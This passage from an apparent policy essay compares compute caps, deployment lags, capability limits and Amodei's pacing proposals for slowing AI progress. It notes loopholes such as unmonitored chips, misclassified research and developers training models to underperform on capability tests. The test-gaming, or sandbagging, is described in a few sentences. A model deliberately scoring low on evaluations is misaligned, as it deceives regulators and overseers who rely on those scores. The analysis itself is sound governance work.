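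The best argument for this design is that it limits an input that research on every kind of method needs. A company that switched from larger pretraining runs to reinforcement learning would still be using its capability budget. The company can also keep earning money from the chips it moves to customer use. In Tadepalli's formula, cutting the share from 64% to 19% slows software progress by 42% if labour stays the same.

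Because the limit applies to a share of compute, it allows more research compute as companies buy chips. A company whose total compute grew 2.6-fold a year, like the world's stock, would be back to its original amount of research compute after about 15 months. Ending the policy could also cause a large spike in research compute, because the company could move chips from customers back to research very quickly.

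The main loophole is classification. Larsen and Dean count any work that improves capabilities as capability research, even if it also improves safety, but they admit there are many edge cases. In the full proposal on their project site, they warn that staff could misclassify work or use outside compute without meaning to deceive. They propose that companies log every job and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and that an outside auditor check them. With extra measures, they think auditors could keep the error to about 6%. If 6% of a company's compute went to capability research unnoticed, that research would actually get 25% of its compute, and software progress would slow by 35% instead of 42%.

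How a company uses the chips it takes away from capability research may matter as much as the slowdown. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its chips among capability research, safety research and customers. In the model, moving chips from customers to early safety research lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51% without delaying any new capability. The best rule Gan tested that also cut capability research lowered the chance by at most one more percentage point. Nearly all the benefit there comes from safeguards, so no measure of AI progress would show it. The result depends on how much a given amount of compute improves safety, which nobody has measured.

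### Deployment lags

Another way to slow research is to make laboratories do it with older AI. In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) define an n-month lag as a rule that a company may use only models at least n months old for AI research. They also consider a freeze, which forbids using any model above a fixed capability level for this work. Both policies reduce labour in Tadepalli's formula, because AI systems now do part of the research.

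Anthropic has begun a small version of this. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that the company will wait 14 days before it uses new frontier models to improve future ones, and may lengthen the delay. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic delays AI training and proposes speed limit* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require a delay of 60 to 90 days.

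The effect depends on how much each model helps to build the next. Suppose a company produces a new model every three months and needs each one to start on the next. A 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 15%, and a 90-day wait would nearly double it. These are upper limits, because people and older models can keep working during the wait.

A lag directly slows the feedback loop in which better AI builds better AI, and it matters more as AI does more of the research. It also gives staff time to test a model before they rely on it. elifland and romeo expect compute caps to slow progress sooner and lags to have more lasting benefits. They rate caps as about as good as lags or slightly better, and would ideally use both.

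A company could evade a lag by running its newest model on chips that nobody monitors. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that almost any limit on research inputs has this weakness, so even a rule about the age of models requires auditing chips. Training compute can also keep growing under a lag. A modeller who measured progress by training compute would therefore find that the policy had no effect, even if research had slowed considerably.

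### Capability limits

A capability limit bars developers from training models beyond a certain level of capability, whatever inputs they use. The best argument for it is that it limits the level of A itself, no matter how efficient training becomes.

The limit is only as good as the measure it uses. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) examine a simple version of OpenAI's idea, in which developers train no model with a lower loss for at least a few months. They think it would do some good but less than other designs. They point out that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text poorly, so its high loss would make it look weak.

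They still consider loss harder to game than a promise to write a convincing safety case, because loss is at least a definite number. A limit based on finished models' test results would also cover reinforcement learning, but a developer could train a model to do badly on the tests.

Capability limits also create the largest overhang, because laboratories would keep accumulating better algorithms, as Zach Stein-Perlman objected in his reply to Davidmanheim. For example, if a limit holds capabilities fixed for a year while chips and algorithms improve as usual, and developers then catch up in three months, the total risk over the four-year period rises from 4% to 9% with ζ = 2 but stays at 4% with ζ = 0.

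### Amodei's call to pace the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei proposes three steps that combine several of these methods, and he does not name one quantity to limit. Companies would give outside evaluators the same kind of access that employees have. Democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of AI, and would then try to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He wants models to keep improving, but slowly enough for developers to make them safe and for outsiders to confirm that they are.

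His best argument is that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers spend it on alignment. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them would have revealed little about the dangers of later ones. Today's models can do both, which makes them worth studying. In a hazard model, his argument means that safeguards improve at least partly with calendar time.

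In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei turns this into proposals for legislation. His five principles are risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on self-improvement, and pacing the frontier as a whole. He rejects a complete halt as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Anthropic has also put off pretraining its next model until at least January 2027, as Lotz reports in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026). In a reply to backslashN, Vladimir Nesov guesses that this model will take about 1.5 × 10^27 operations, three times as many as in the largest run Epoch AI knows of. If he is right, a modeller who measures progress by training compute would see a pause and then a jump.

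The main loophole is that nobody has defined the pace. Leicht warns that policymakers may rush to adopt a flawed version later if no one works out the details now. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself, and notes that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A rule that keeps competitors the same distance behind can benefit the leader. Embedded evaluators partly address this conflict of interest, but only if they can publish what they find.

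### When a measure becomes a target

All these designs are subject to Goodhart's law, the economist Charles Goodhart's observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people have a reason to manipulate it. A low share of capability research may mean that a company is doing little of it, but once a limit is in place, it may instead mean that the company has learned to call the work something else.

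This damages a hazard model as well as the policy. The modeller used data from years when nobody was trying to stay below a limit to estimate how the hazard relates to the measure. Suppose each index point used to raise the hazard by 15%, and developers now train their models to score 5 points too low. The modeller will underestimate the hazard by about half, because 1.15^5 is about 2.

A modeller can reduce the problem by tracking progress with a measure that the law doesn't limit. If the law caps research compute, for example, an index shows whether models are improving more slowly. If the law caps the index, revenue and research speed can show whether developers are deliberately lowering their models' test scores. This check works best when manipulating both measures would hurt the developer, for example by forcing it to sell customers a weaker model.

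### The strongest cases for speed and for delay

The case for speeding up is strongest if progress includes the safeguards. Faster, Please! illustrates Trammell and Aschenbrenner's argument with a world that needs ten steps to make AI safe. If the world takes those steps in five years instead of 20, it spends a quarter as long in danger. The argument assumes a broad progress variable, such as the total technology behind economic output, which rises when someone invents a better defence as well as when someone builds a stronger model. It also assumes ζ is below 1, and the quarter figure requires ζ = 0.

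Those assumptions suit some dangers from existing AI. Criminals can use current models to attack software until defenders repair it, and better AI could speed up the repairs. But if the ten steps require years of study or new laws, faster AI progress won't bring them forward in proportion. When ζ = 0 and safeguards advanced with calendar time, the cap lowered risk in both models. The case for speed therefore requires both a low ζ and safeguards that keep pace with AI progress.

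The case for slowing down is strongest when progress is measured by frontier capability or by AI's role in AI research, because those measures show the recent acceleration. The usual argument assumes that ζ is above 1, but Amodei's can work without that assumption. If safeguards improve quickly enough over calendar time, slower progress lowers the risk even when ζ is 0.

Under both versions, if the United States slows down and China does not, the frontier may advance almost as fast as before, but under someone else's control. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that limits on American companies would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker models to distil and worse algorithms to steal. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) adds that the real American advantage is a roughly ninefold lead in AI compute, which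 a slowdown in research would not remove.

The advantage in compute also makes it easier for American companies to catch up when a limit ends, which is dangerous if ζ is above 1. The case for slowing down therefore depends on a government that can both slow frontier development and restrain the rush to catch up afterward. It also depends on which measure the government watches, because a regulator who tracked only training compute would see none of the acceleration that prompted Amodei's call and would have little reason to act on it.
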